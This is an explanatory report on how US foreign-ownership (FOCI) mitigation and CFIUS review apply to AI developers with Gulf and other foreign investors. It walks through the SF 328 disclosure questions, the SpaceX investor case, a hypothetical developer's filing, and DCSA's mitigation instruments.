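# Foreign ownership mitigation and CFIUS review as government levers over AI developers

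## What the two regimes are and when each applies

The United States government has two legal regimes that limit foreign influence over American companies. The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) protect classified information. A company in which a foreign interest holds too much power cannot do classified work until it changes its governance to the government's satisfaction, a process called FOCI mitigation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments and White House offices chaired by the Treasury, covers national security more broadly. It reviews foreign purchases of US businesses and some smaller investments in them, and it can set conditions on a deal or recommend that the President block it.

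Both regimes matter to the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because several of them work for the US military and have also taken money from Gulf governments. MGX, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi, joined a funding round for Elon Musk's xAI in January 2026, then co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February and a $122 billion round for OpenAI in March, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that Qatar's state fund has also invested in Anthropic. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain, describes close dealings between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, three of which have MGX as an investor. Depending on the terms of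 the investment, an investor may vote on who runs the company, sit in its board meetings or see its technical plans. It may even be able to get access to the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were buying American stocks and bonds and some critics suspected political motives. Its purpose was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", according to a Treasury memorandum cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. The committee met ten times in its first five years. In 1988, amid alarm over Japanese acquisitions, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the President block a foreign takeover on security grounds, and President Reagan delegated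 the reviews to CFIUS. In 2006 DP World, a company controlled by the Dubai government, tried to buy the operations at six US ports. The uproar in Congress led DP World to sell them to an American owner, and a 2007 act gave CFIUS a basis in statute. A 2018 act, prompted mainly by Chinese investment in technology companies, extended CFIUS review to some investments that don't give the foreign investor control. The FOCI rules come instead from the National Industrial Security Program, which an executive order set up in January 1993 to protect classified information held by contractors.

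### Shares, seats and rights

Under both regimes, officials look at an investor's rights, which the size of its stake only roughly indicates. Holders of voting shares elect the board of directors and usually vote on mergers and other large changes. Non-voting shares carry a claim on the company's value but no vote. Suppose a company has 400 voting shares, with one vote each, and 600 non-voting shares. A fund that buys 300 of the non-voting shares owns 30 percent of the company but cannot vote for directors. A founder with 210 of the voting shares owns 21 percent but is the controlling shareholder, with more than half the votes.

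The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions. An investor with a board seat can name a director, who votes and receives the board's papers. A board observer attends meetings and usually reads the same papers, but has no vote. Information rights are a company's promises to send an investor certain material, such as accounts or business plans. An investor can hold them without a board seat or voting shares.

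An investor's right to appoint a director can change the government's response a good deal. *Mitigation Agreements*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most FOCI cases, gives two examples. In the first, a British national owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock and cannot appoint a director. A formal board resolution may be enough. In the second, a Danish corporation owns 25 percent and can appoint a director. DCSA may then want a security control agreement, under which a cleared US citizen with no ties to the investor joins the board.

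Much investment also passes through funds. A fund's general partner chooses what to buy and votes the shares, while its limited partners supply the money and ordinarily have no say over individual holdings. A Gulf state can own part of an AI developer directly, or it can be a limited partner in an American fund that does, in which case the developer's list of shareholders shows the fund and not the state.

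### FOCI: a condition of classified work

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024), Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the FOCI rules for contractors. A US company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct or decide matters of management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. This power can come from shares, a contract, or influence over who joins the board.

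An earlier rule, the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), explains the concern about foreign ownership. A company's owner decides who gets paid, which contracts to pursue and who may see the information that comes with them. If the owner is foreign and the contracts are classified, that authority extends to the classified information unless something limits it.

FOCI review applies when a company needs access to classified information. The company cannot apply on its own for a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it is eligible for such access. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and may do so as early as the bidding stage. The company then discloses its foreign interests on the SF 328 form, and the responsible security agency decides whether they amount to FOCI. For most contractors that agency is the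 Department of Defense, acting through DCSA. The Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence have their own authority in the program.

A company under FOCI stays ineligible until it puts acceptable measures in place. These range from a board resolution to a transfer of the foreign owner's votes to government-approved US citizens. The government-wide rule, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, requires the agency to refuse eligibility if no measure would be sufficient.

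A military contract does not by itself start this process. Part 117 defines a classified contract as one whose performance requires access to classified information, so a developer can sell the Pentagon an unclassified writing assistant without a clearance. An AI company could easily miss that the rules also apply when staff do not need classified information for their work but could see or overhear it, and reasonable physical precautions cannot prevent this. An engineer who maintains a model inside a classified facility might well be in that position.

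### CFIUS: review of a transaction

CFIUS gets its authority from section 721 of the Defense Production Act and from Treasury regulations, mainly Part 800 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists nine members: the US Trade Representative, the director of the White House science office, and the heads of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but supplies an analysis of the threat the investor poses.

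A deal triggers CFIUS review. CFIUS can review a purchase that could give a foreign person control of a US business, certain non-controlling investments in businesses with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of real estate. The U.S. Code section *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers* defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone exercises it. The wording is close to the FOCI definition, except that it does not involve classified information, so a developer that has never held any can still be the subject of a CFIUS case.

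Filing is voluntary for most deals and mandatory for a few. Investors may still choose to file because clearance by CFIUS gives a deal a "safe harbor", meaning that the government will not reopen it except in special circumstances, such as a material misstatement by the parties. A deal that nobody filed remains open to review indefinitely. According to its annual report for 2025, CFIUS can call in such a deal, before or after completion, if a member has reason to think that the law covers it and that it may raise a security concern.

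Only the President can prohibit a transaction. To do so, the President must have credible evidence that the foreign investor might act to impair national security, and must find that no other law gives adequate authority to deal with the risk.

Investors from the United Arab Emirates accounted for 61 of the full-length CFIUS filings from 2023 to 2025, or 9 percent, according to *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a review by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis whose count includes refiled cases. Most of the deals behind those filings are not publicly known. The law requires CFIUS to keep secret what the parties submit, and even the fact that they filed, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether the committee has examined a particular Gulf stake in an AI developer.

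### What falls outside both

Neither regime gives the government a general power to supervise AI companies. Company A, a hypothetical developer, trains large models and sells them to businesses. All its shareholders are American, and it neither has nor wants classified contracts. DCSA therefore has no clearance to withhold from it, and CFIUS has no foreign investment to review, however capable or dangerous its models become.

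Company A can be subject to one regime without the other. If an agency sponsors it for a clearance while its shareholders are still all American, it must complete the SF 328, but there is no foreign investment for CFIUS to review. If it sells a stake to a Gulf fund and does no classified work, the deal may be subject to CFIUS review, but DCSA has no role.

The two regimes also differ in how a company can get out of them. FOCI mitigation is a condition of doing classified work, so a company that finds it too burdensome can give up that work. Doing so would not end CFIUS's authority, which comes from the investment itself. According to Kirkland & Ellis, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui in 2025 to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment that it had bought in 2020, and the Justice Department sued when Suirui failed to comply.

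FOCI is also wider because it is a standing condition of the clearance, and DCSA can revisit it whenever the company's circumstances change, even if no one has bought shares. A large loan from a Gulf bank or heavy dependence on a Gulf customer would not ordinarily be an investment for CFIUS to review, but either could count as foreign influence over a cleared contractor. Possible remedies under Part 117 include changing loan agreements and reducing foreign income.

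FOCI requirements may soon extend beyond classified work. In May 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) proposed contract rules, based on the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2020 and 2021, that would require "covered" contractors and subcontractors to tell DCSA who ultimately owns them and whether they are under FOCI. They would have to maintain any required mitigation for the life of the contract, according to *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Covington expected a final rule later in the year. A developer with only unclassified Pentagon work could then face FOCI conditions, even with no clearance at stake, if it met the definition of a covered contractor.

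### When a foreign investor buys into a cleared contractor

Suppose now that Company A has a clearance, and a Gulf state fund offers to buy 12 percent of its voting shares with the right to a board seat. Both regimes may apply to the deal. Under Part 117, the two reviews run in parallel as separate processes, with different time limits and considerations.

Company A has to act first on the FOCI side. A cleared company must notify its security agency as soon as a foreign interest opens negotiations for a merger, acquisition or takeover. It must identify the investor and the type of transaction, and include a plan for dealing with the resulting FOCI. A minority purchase like this one may not count as a takeover, but it would still be a significant change to Company A's SF 328, which the company would have to update. The existing clearance can continue while the company negotiates in good faith,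 if there is no sign that classified information is at risk.

Meanwhile, Company A and the fund decide whether they must, or should, file with CFIUS. If they file a full notice, the committee has 45 days for its first review and can add an investigation of another 45. The FOCI negotiation has no comparable deadline and lasts until DCSA is satisfied. If DCSA and the company cannot agree on the main terms of a mitigation plan, DCSA may recommend that CFIUS open a full investigation.

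Company A could pass one review and fail the other. If CFIUS clears the investment but the FOCI talks fail, the fund may buy its shares, but DCSA will invalidate the company's clearance. Company A could then win no new classified contracts, and could continue existing ones only if the agency that awarded them agreed. Conversely, DCSA might accept a security control agreement that keeps the fund's director away from classified work, while CFIUS objects to what that director would learn about the company's commercial models.

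The statutory test for CFIUS action encourages a division of labor between the two regimes. CFIUS closes a case when other laws adequately address the security concern, so a sound FOCI agreement can resolve the concerns about classified contracts and leave the committee to deal with any others.

Officials used both ideas before the President had the power to block a takeover. In 1983 a Japanese firm bid for an American maker of specialty steel. The Defense Department classified the metals, which went into military aircraft, and the bidder withdrew. Four years later the department objected when a French firm tried to buy the computer division of a US multinational, because the division did classified work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the classified contracts moved to the American parent and the sale went through. An AI developer could try something similar today by putting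 its classified work in a separate subsidiary, since under Part 117 the government assesses parent and subsidiary separately for clearance. DCSA would still trace the ownership chain above the parent.

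## Tracing who owns and influences an AI developer

Companies list their foreign interests on a form called the SF 328. A company representative signs it, and a knowingly false answer is a federal crime. GSA's page in the federal forms library, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), dates the current edition to February 2026. According to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, a guide for employers of cleared staff, this edition has nine questions and the same numerical thresholds as the previous one. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), includes detailed instructions on the documents that must support each answer.

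The government estimates that the form takes 100 minutes on average. A developer with several foreign funds among its shareholders will need much longer, because every "yes" answer requires documents. A "yes" does not by itself disqualify the company.

### The nine questions

A company must answer yes to Question 1 if a foreign person owns, directly or through other entities, 5 percent or more of any class of its stock, including non-voting shares. Because the test applies to each class, a small stake in the company can require a yes. For example, an investor whose 2 percent stake was all in a class that made up a tenth of the company's stock would own 20 percent of that class. The instructions also require the company to add up holdings by investors from the same country or corporate group, so two funds from one Gulf state with 3 percent each would count as 6 percent.

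The company hands over its capitalization table, which lists its shareholders, along with its shareholder agreements and a chart of every entity above it. Where ownership and control are separate, the chart must show both. The assessor looks for the person or government at the top of each chain and for investors whose voting power is out of proportion to their investment.

Question 3 covers foreign directors and managers. Question 8 covers directors and managers of any nationality who also work for, advise or represent a foreign person, so a company must disclose an American board member who works for a foreign investor. Question 4 covers any foreign person with power over the choice of directors or managers, or over any company decision, even if that person has never used it. Jones's example is an unused veto in a shareholder agreement. A list of shareholdings does not show such rights,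 so an assessor has to read the charter and the contracts.

Under question 6, the company must disclose debt of any size to a foreign person, including debt to an American lender that foreigners control. The assessor checks whether the lender could convert the loan into shares, seize shares pledged as security, or take over operations after a default. A developer that borrows heavily to build data centers could be more exposed to influence from its lenders than from its shareholders.

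Question 7 sets thresholds of 5 percent of revenue or net income from any single foreign person and 15 percent from all foreign persons together. The second threshold was 30 percent until the 2025 revision, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). A developer that sells subscriptions around the world could easily pass 15 percent without a single foreign shareholder. Thousands of small subscribers have little influence over a company, so an assessor would worry more about one foreign customer whose business the company depended on.

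Question 5 is the broadest, covering any contract, grant or arrangement with a foreign person. The 2025 revision added side letters, private agreements that give one investor terms the others don't have, such as extra information or a board observer. A company with many small foreign contracts may summarize them by country if they are unrelated to defense and bring in under 5 percent of its income. It must still name every supplier of foreign products or services used in its government work, and any foreign provider of services that substantially help it operate, such as information technology.

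Question 2 covers foreign businesses in which the company owns 10 percent or more, such as an overseas research subsidiary. Question 9 covers anything else that could let a foreign person access government information or harm a government contract.

None of the nine questions mentions model weights. An investor's or partner's access to the weights would most likely come up under question 5, which covers technology-sharing agreements. An assessor should therefore ask directly who can copy the weights and whose computers hold them.

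### How an owner disappears from view

The form does not make clear whether a company must disclose a state that invests through a fund as a limited partner. Suppose a Gulf state supplies 60 percent of the money in an American fund that owns 10 percent of a developer. The state has a 6 percent economic interest in the developer but casts no votes. The form defines a beneficial owner as someone with power to vote a share or direct its sale, which would exclude the state, but Question 1 also covers indirect ownership, which might include it. A careful company would disclose the interest and explain who votes the shares.

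Longer chains are harder to trace. An investor might own a company in the British Virgin Islands that puts money into a feeder fund in the Cayman Islands. The feeder fund collects money from investors and passes it on to a Delaware fund, which buys the developer's shares. The developer's capitalization table shows only the Delaware fund. To find the investor, the developer has to ask that fund's manager who its investors are, then ask the manager of the Cayman feeder the same question, and so on up the chain. Any of these managers may have promised confidentiality.

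The company's representative certifies the form only to the best of their knowledge, so an honest answer can still miss the real owner. DCSA has some leverage because it can treat a form that lacks required information as incomplete, and the company cannot get its clearance until the form is complete.

### The Chinese investors in SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is an unusually detailed public example. It builds spy satellites for the Pentagon, and it became an AI developer in February 2026 when it acquired xAI. Some of its government contracts require facility clearances. Before its stock market listing in June, SpaceX warned investors that without those clearances it might be unable to bid on, win or perform some classified programs.

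SpaceX kept its full ownership secret while it was private. Some of it became public because two investors fought a lawsuit in Delaware and ProPublica, an investigative news organization, went to court to unseal the records. One of the investors, Iqbaljit Kahlon, runs Tomales Bay Capital, which bought SpaceX stock, placed it in funds and sold interests in those funds. According to a March 2025 ProPublica report, Kahlon testified that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors because of its defense work but found them "acceptable" if they came through offshore vehicles.

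SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, testified that the company had no formal policy on investment from countries the US government regards as adversaries. But he asked fund managers to avoid Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean owners, because such owners could make government contracts harder to win.

In 2021 Kahlon offered a Shanghai-based company a financial stake along with quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to SpaceX and a chance to interview Johnsen. The company sent $50 million, but SpaceX had the deal canceled after the plan became public.

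In testimony made public in October 2025, Kahlon also said some Chinese investors were "directly on the cap table", meaning they owned SpaceX shares themselves rather than through a middleman's fund. Kahlon was close to SpaceX's leadership and in a position to know, but the testimony includes no names or amounts. SpaceX did not answer ProPublica's questions about it.

In a February 5, 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim argued that SpaceX could be under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) and called for an immediate review (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They relied on section 819 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, one of the laws behind the contract rules the Pentagon proposed in May 2026. They wrote that SpaceX's acquisition of xAI made their questions more pressing.

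The senators asked 11 questions, including how many SpaceX shares were held by investors with ties to China or other adversary countries, and whether those investors could see nonpublic information about contracts, supply chains or technology. They asked whether SpaceX was subject to FOCI mitigation, whether the department had ever reviewed it for FOCI, and what DCSA had done about the risks. They also asked whether the department had worked with the Treasury and CFIUS on the investments.

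The senators acknowledged that no public information showed what percentage of SpaceX such investors owned or whether they had any influence over its governance. They set a deadline of February 20, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon replied. House Democrats had sent Hegseth a letter on the same subject in 2025, also without any clear result.

In June 2026, ProPublica obtained the investor list of Kahlon's firm. At least a dozen investors had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. Their investments, made between 2018 and 2021, ranged from $800,000 to $40 million. The largest was equal to about 0.1 percent of SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion.

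One $15 million investment came from an entity owned by David Su, co-founder of a Beijing venture capital firm that had also backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX. The firm told ProPublica that Su was a Singapore citizen and had received no nonpublic information about SpaceX. ProPublica noted that there was no evidence Su had done anything improper.

The list did not always show whose money it was. A Delaware company called HAL9001 Partners Fund I had invested roughly $10 million, and its ultimate owners remain unknown, so an American shell company can hide an investor just as an offshore one can. Funds affiliated with Bracket Capital, an investment firm with an office in Qatar, had invested about $48 million. Kahlon had told Johnsen in an email that Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the records do not specify whether that money was in these deals.

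A lawyer for Tomales Bay Capital said its investors were passive and had received only fund accounts and quarterly valuations. The lawyer also said that most if not all of them were not citizens of adversary countries, and that some with Russian or Chinese mailing addresses lived elsewhere. If that is right, the investments on the list gave their holders no influence and little information. The offer to the Shanghai company is more worrying, even though SpaceX stopped that deal, because visits and interviews with a senior executive could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service whatever the size of the stake.

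The 5 percent threshold in question 1 is poorly suited to such cases. SpaceX could have left each of these investors out of its answer unless the holdings from one country together reached 5 percent. To find out what an investor had been promised, DCSA would have needed the middleman's agreements and correspondence, which SpaceX might not have had.

### What a stock market listing changes

A private company can usually refuse a buyer. SpaceX still had some of that power at its initial public offering, where it barred investors from China and Hong Kong. At least one other AI company also shut out Chinese investors when it went public, according to The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026). Such a bar covers only the shares sold in the offering, and the company has little control over who buys them once they trade on an exchange.

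A listed company also knows less about its owners, because investors commonly hold their shares in "street name", with a brokerage firm as the registered holder. An older version of the form, the NRC's *Standard Form 328*, had a separate question on whether 10 percent or more of any class of voting shares was in street names or with nominees, who hold shares for someone else. The 2025 revision moved this into question 1 and lowered the threshold to 5 percent, which most listed companies will exceed. A company over the threshold must identify each foreign institution with 5 percent or more of its voting securities. It must also report whether any investor has tried, even unsuccessfully, to influence management appointments or strategy.

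Securities law makes some owners of publicly traded developers visible. An investor that acquires more than 5 percent of a listed class of voting shares generally has to disclose the stake publicly, and large investment managers report their listed holdings every quarter. A smaller foreign holder outside those rules can remain unknown to both the public and the company.

A company that goes public must disclose the rights attached to its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes two main classes for investors. Class A shares have one vote each, while Class N shares ordinarily have none and belong mainly to strategic business partners. Class A holders still have limited power, because a trust generally elects most of the board and a share held by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters.

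A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A foreign fund that bought Class N shares from an American company would then acquire votes that the seller never had. An assessor should therefore check both a share's current rights and how a transfer would change them.

### Foreign stakes known in late 2026

MGX has the broadest set of holdings among the Gulf investors. It is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, founded it with the AI conglomerate G42. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). An assessor could therefore easily identify the government behind MGX, but would find it harder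 to learn what the fund may see and decide at each company. Semafor does not report the size, share class or board rights of MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

Qatar's state fund, the QIA, has invested in both xAI and Anthropic, but its share of each company and its rights as an investor are not public. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI. After SpaceX acquired xAI, Humain's stake became about 0.24 percent of SpaceX, far below the form's threshold. Any special rights Humain received are also undisclosed.

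GIC, a Singapore state investment fund, had already invested in Anthropic before it led the company's $30 billion round in February 2026 with the American investment firm Coatue, according to GIC (2026). In May, GIC was one of six leaders of a $65 billion round that also included MGX and Temasek, another Singapore state investor, according to GIC (2026). Because GIC and Temasek are both from Singapore, Anthropic would have to count their holdings together on an SF 328.

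The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If that figure includes the new money, the investors in the round, more than 20 of them named, together bought just under 7 percent of the company. No state fund is likely to have reached 5 percent through that round alone, but shares from earlier rounds would add to its total. A fund with less than 5 percent of the company could also hold more than 5 percent of one class of its shares.

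The Japanese technology investor SoftBank has a much larger stake. It held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, more than twice the threshold in question 1. That percentage alone does not show how many votes SoftBank has or whether it gets information that other shareholders do not.

An outsider can therefore often answer question 1 roughly, but can seldom answer questions 4 and 5, on powers and private agreements. DCSA can demand this information from any company that wants a clearance. The public cannot expect to see a completed SF 328, because the government withholds forms submitted in confidence from freedom-of-information requests wherever an exemption applies.

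### Company A fills in the form

Suppose from here on that Company A has 3 million users and an agency has sponsored it for work at the Top Secret level. It has 75 million voting shares and 25 million non-voting shares. A Gulf state fund owns 6 million non-voting shares and may send an observer to board meetings. A Japanese company owns 9 million voting shares, which give it 12 percent of the votes, and appoints one director. A Cayman Islands vehicle owns 1 million non-voting shares for investors whose names Company A does not know. Americans own the rest.

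| SF 328 question | Answer | Company A's facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foreign ownership of 5 percent or more of any class | Yes | The Gulf fund has 24 percent of the non-voting shares, and the Japanese company has 12 percent of the voting shares |
| 2. Ownership of 10 percent or more of a foreign business | Yes | Company A owns a sales subsidiary in London |
| 3. Foreign directors or managers | Yes | The Japanese company's director is a Japanese citizen |
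| 4. Foreign power over appointments or decisions | Yes | The Japanese company appoints one director |
| 5. Agreements with foreign persons | Yes | Both investors have investment agreements, and a side letter gives the Gulf fund its observer |
| 6. Foreign debt | No | Company A's only loan is from an American-owned bank |
| 7a. 5 percent of revenue from one foreign person | No | The largest foreign customer provides 4 percent |
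| 7b. 15 percent of revenue from all foreign persons | Yes | Foreign customers together provide 18 percent |
| 8. Directors or managers with foreign positions | Yes | The Japanese director is also an executive of the Japanese company |
| 9. Any other foreign influence | No, with an explanation | Company A knows of no influence by the Cayman vehicle's investors, but cannot name them |

Company A answers yes to at least part of seven of the nine questions, which is less alarming than it looks. The London subsidiary and foreign subscribers are ordinary for a software business, and under the old 30 percent threshold it would have answered no to question 7b.

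The Japanese company is the largest foreign holder and probably the easiest to assess, since its identity, votes and board seat are documented. DCSA would want to know what its director learns about classified work and who at the parent company hears about it.

A summary of voting power would omit the Gulf fund, which has no votes, but the fund may learn of plans for new models through its observer. DCSA would need the side letter to see whether the observer must leave the room for some subjects and whether the fund is allowed to pass what it learns to other state companies.

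The Cayman vehicle owns 4 percent of the non-voting shares, just under the threshold. Company A should still list it and explain what is unknown, because an omission can be grounds for refusing a clearance. Company A should also ask the vehicle's manager for the investors' names and citizenships, and for any promises to give them information. If the investors come from the same country as the Gulf fund, the combined holding rises to 7 percent of the company. Chinese investors could concern DCSA more than the Japanese company, which holds 12 percent of the votes, because the agency also weighs espionage against US targets and unauthorized technology transfer. If the manager refuses to name the investors, Company A could offer to buy the shares back.

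## Choosing the FOCI mitigation instrument

After a company files its SF 328, DCSA follows Part 117, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), to decide whether the company is under FOCI, how much risk this creates for classified work, and which measures, if any, would reduce the risk enough. A company may need no mitigation, for example if its foreign shareholders hold small stakes and its foreign customers are scattered. It can appeal the finding.

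The remedy depends on the source of the foreign party's power over the company. If it comes from a loan or a large customer, the company might refinance the loan, show that it could survive without the customer, or separate the unit that does the classified work. If it comes from shares, DCSA usually picks one of five standard instruments. These range from a board resolution, which barely restricts the investor, to a voting trust, under which the investor gives up legal title to its shares.

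### Unclassified contracts above $5 million

Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required the Department of Defense to extend FOCI review to companies with contracts above $5 million, whether or not the work is classified. In May 2024, the department set out its internal policy in DoD Instruction 5205.87. The instruction makes DCSA responsible for examining who ultimately owns these companies and for proposing ways to reduce any risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures for Most Awards*. The instruction is addressed to Pentagon offices, so the department also needs a contract clause to bind contractors.

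The department originally meant to finish the rule containing that clause in 2021, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. It did not publish a proposal until May 7, 2026, and took comments until July 6. It had apparently not issued a final rule by early December, so the new duties do not yet bind AI developers.

Under the Department of Defense proposal, a contracting officer could award or extend a covered contract only if DCSA's database showed the company as eligible. The company would submit an SF 328 with its bid. If the department found a risk that it could mitigate, the company would have to accept the mitigation measures at the time of award and carry them out within 90 days. If the company's ownership changed during the contract in a way that might put it under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the new owner.

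The proposed test for companies without a clearance is broader than the one for classified work. It covers a foreign interest's power over management that may put national security at risk or compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes". It also covers foreign influence that could harm the company's performance of the contract, even if no sensitive information is involved.

The rule generally exempts commercial products and services, so by default it would not cover many AI services, such as a chatbot subscription that any business can buy. But according to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026), a senior defense official could apply the rule to a commercial contract after finding that it poses a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. A model that summarizes personnel records or helps plan supply routes could easily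 meet that description. A model that a developer builds specially for the military might not count as commercial at all.

It is hard to predict how often the official would make such a finding, because the department has not yet named the official and its explanation of the rule gives mixed signals. The department argues that a blanket exemption for commercial goods would undermine the law, because the risk comes from a company's owners and not necessarily from its product. Yet in estimating the rule's impact, it assumes that no purely commercial award will be covered, because it cannot know how many exceptions there will be.

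The rule could cover a developer that works for the Pentagon only as a subcontractor. The $5 million threshold applies at every tier, and a contractor would have to check that each subcontractor above the threshold was eligible. A developer that supplies a model to a defense software company could therefore have to disclose its owners, unless the commercial exemption applied.

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, a rough figure based on assumed numbers of bidders and subcontractors. The Government Accountability Office's audit *Industrial Security* (2026) found that DCSA added 42 people at its headquarters in fiscal year 2025, partly for this work. That seems a small increase if tens of thousands of companies have to send DCSA their forms. The contractors' association PSC supports risk-based reviews but warned of delays in awarding contracts and asked for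 clear timelines for DCSA's reviews.

### What DCSA weighs

DCSA considers eight factors together when it decides whether a company is under FOCI and what to do about it:

- any record of espionage against US targets, whether economic or governmental
- any enforcement actions against the company for transferring technology without authorization
- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts
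- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would receive
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign interest, including every parent company up the chain
- any security and information-sharing agreements between the United States and the investor's country
- full or partial ownership or control by a foreign government
- anything else that shows an ability to influence the company

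The regulations do not assign weights or scores to the factors DCSA considers. A lawyer can usually predict the instrument from the ownership pattern, but is much less able to predict whether DCSA will accept a particular investor. A Gulf state fund's government ownership counts against it, a disadvantage that a privately owned Japanese company with the same stake would not have. DCSA also considers the company's work, so it might accept an investor in a company that handles Secret maintenance records but object to the same investor in one that analyzes Top Secret intelligence.

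### Board resolution

Kitzman (2023), in *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update*, matches each instrument to an ownership pattern. A board resolution applies when a minority investor cannot appoint a director or make management decisions. The investor keeps its shares and any voting rights, and the company's board does not change.

In the resolution, the directors name the foreign shareholder and state the number and type of its shares. They certify that the shareholder does not need classified information, will not receive any, and can be denied access to it. Under the government-wide rule in the eCFR, they also certify that the shareholder's representatives will not hold positions from which they could influence classified work. The board confirms each year that the resolution is still effective.

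A board resolution takes almost nothing from the investor, which had no right to classified information anyway. It is enough for a fund that wants only a financial return. Its weakness is that it adds no new director to watch the investor. The directors who certify that the investor has no influence may also hope to raise more money from it next year.

### Security control agreement

A security control agreement (SCA) is for an investor that does not control the company but has a right to a board seat. The investor still votes its shares, and its representative on the board, called an inside director, takes part in ordinary business decisions. The board must also include at least one outside director, a US citizen and resident with a security clearance and no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the investor.

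The board also sets up a government security committee of the outside directors and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. The committee oversees classified and export-controlled matters, and the inside director cannot serve on it. An SCA does not limit the level of classified information the company can receive, so a company with a foreign director can still do Top Secret work.

The burden on the investor is modest. Its director must stay out of some discussions, and an outsider attends the rest. The company has to find a suitable outside director and report to DCSA every year.

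An SCA is a good fit for keeping classified documents from a foreign director, but it is less useful when the concern is the developer's main business. Plans for a new commercial model may be neither classified nor export-controlled, in which case the standard terms would let the inside director read them. DCSA can add restrictions, but its purpose under Part 117 is to protect classified information and classified contracts.

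### Special security agreement

A company needs a stronger arrangement if a foreign investor owns most of it or effectively controls it. Under a special security agreement (SSA), the investor keeps its votes and its representatives on the board, called inside directors, but outside directors must outnumber them. The standard SSA board in DCSA's comparison of the instruments has three outside directors, one or two cleared company officers, and one or two inside directors. On a board of seven, a foreign investor that owned every share would have two seats.

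A special security agreement (SSA) appeals to industrial buyers because it lets the foreign owner keep a direct voice in how the company is run. The owner can pursue a common strategy with its new subsidiary and, with approval, share some services. In return, it gives up the board majority its shares would normally bring, and outside directors monitor its decisions. The agreement expires after five years, so the owner cannot count on keeping the same terms.

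The protection depends heavily on the outside directors. Because they must have no previous connection with the company, they may need a long time to understand it, and an owner's representatives who know the business well could have more influence than their two votes alone would give them. At an AI developer, an outside director would also need enough technical knowledge to recognize when answering an innocent-looking request for test results could reveal how a classified system works.

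An SSA also restricts the company's access to proscribed information, a legal term for five sensitive categories:

- Top Secret information
- special access programs, which have tighter controls than ordinary classified programs
- sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods
- communications security material, such as cryptographic keys
- restricted data about nuclear weapons

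### National interest determinations

A company under an SSA can ordinarily receive proscribed information only if the government makes a national interest determination, which is a finding that the company's access is consistent with US national security. The process begins when the agency awarding the contract says that the company needs the information and DCSA proposes an SSA as the mitigation.

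DCSA can decide alone on Top Secret information and special access programs. For the other categories, it needs the agreement of the agency in charge: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented intelligence, the National Security Agency for communications security, and the Department of Energy for restricted data. Each agency has 30 days to agree or refuse in writing. An agency that needs more information can take longer, with an update every 30 days.

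An approval may cover one contract, a whole program, or all future access to the same category. The company can start work on one category while it waits for approval for another. If an agency refuses, the company cannot receive that agency's information, and DCSA considers whether the reason for the refusal calls for a different instrument. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the policies defined the requirements clearly but did not properly divide the roles, according to Inside Defense.

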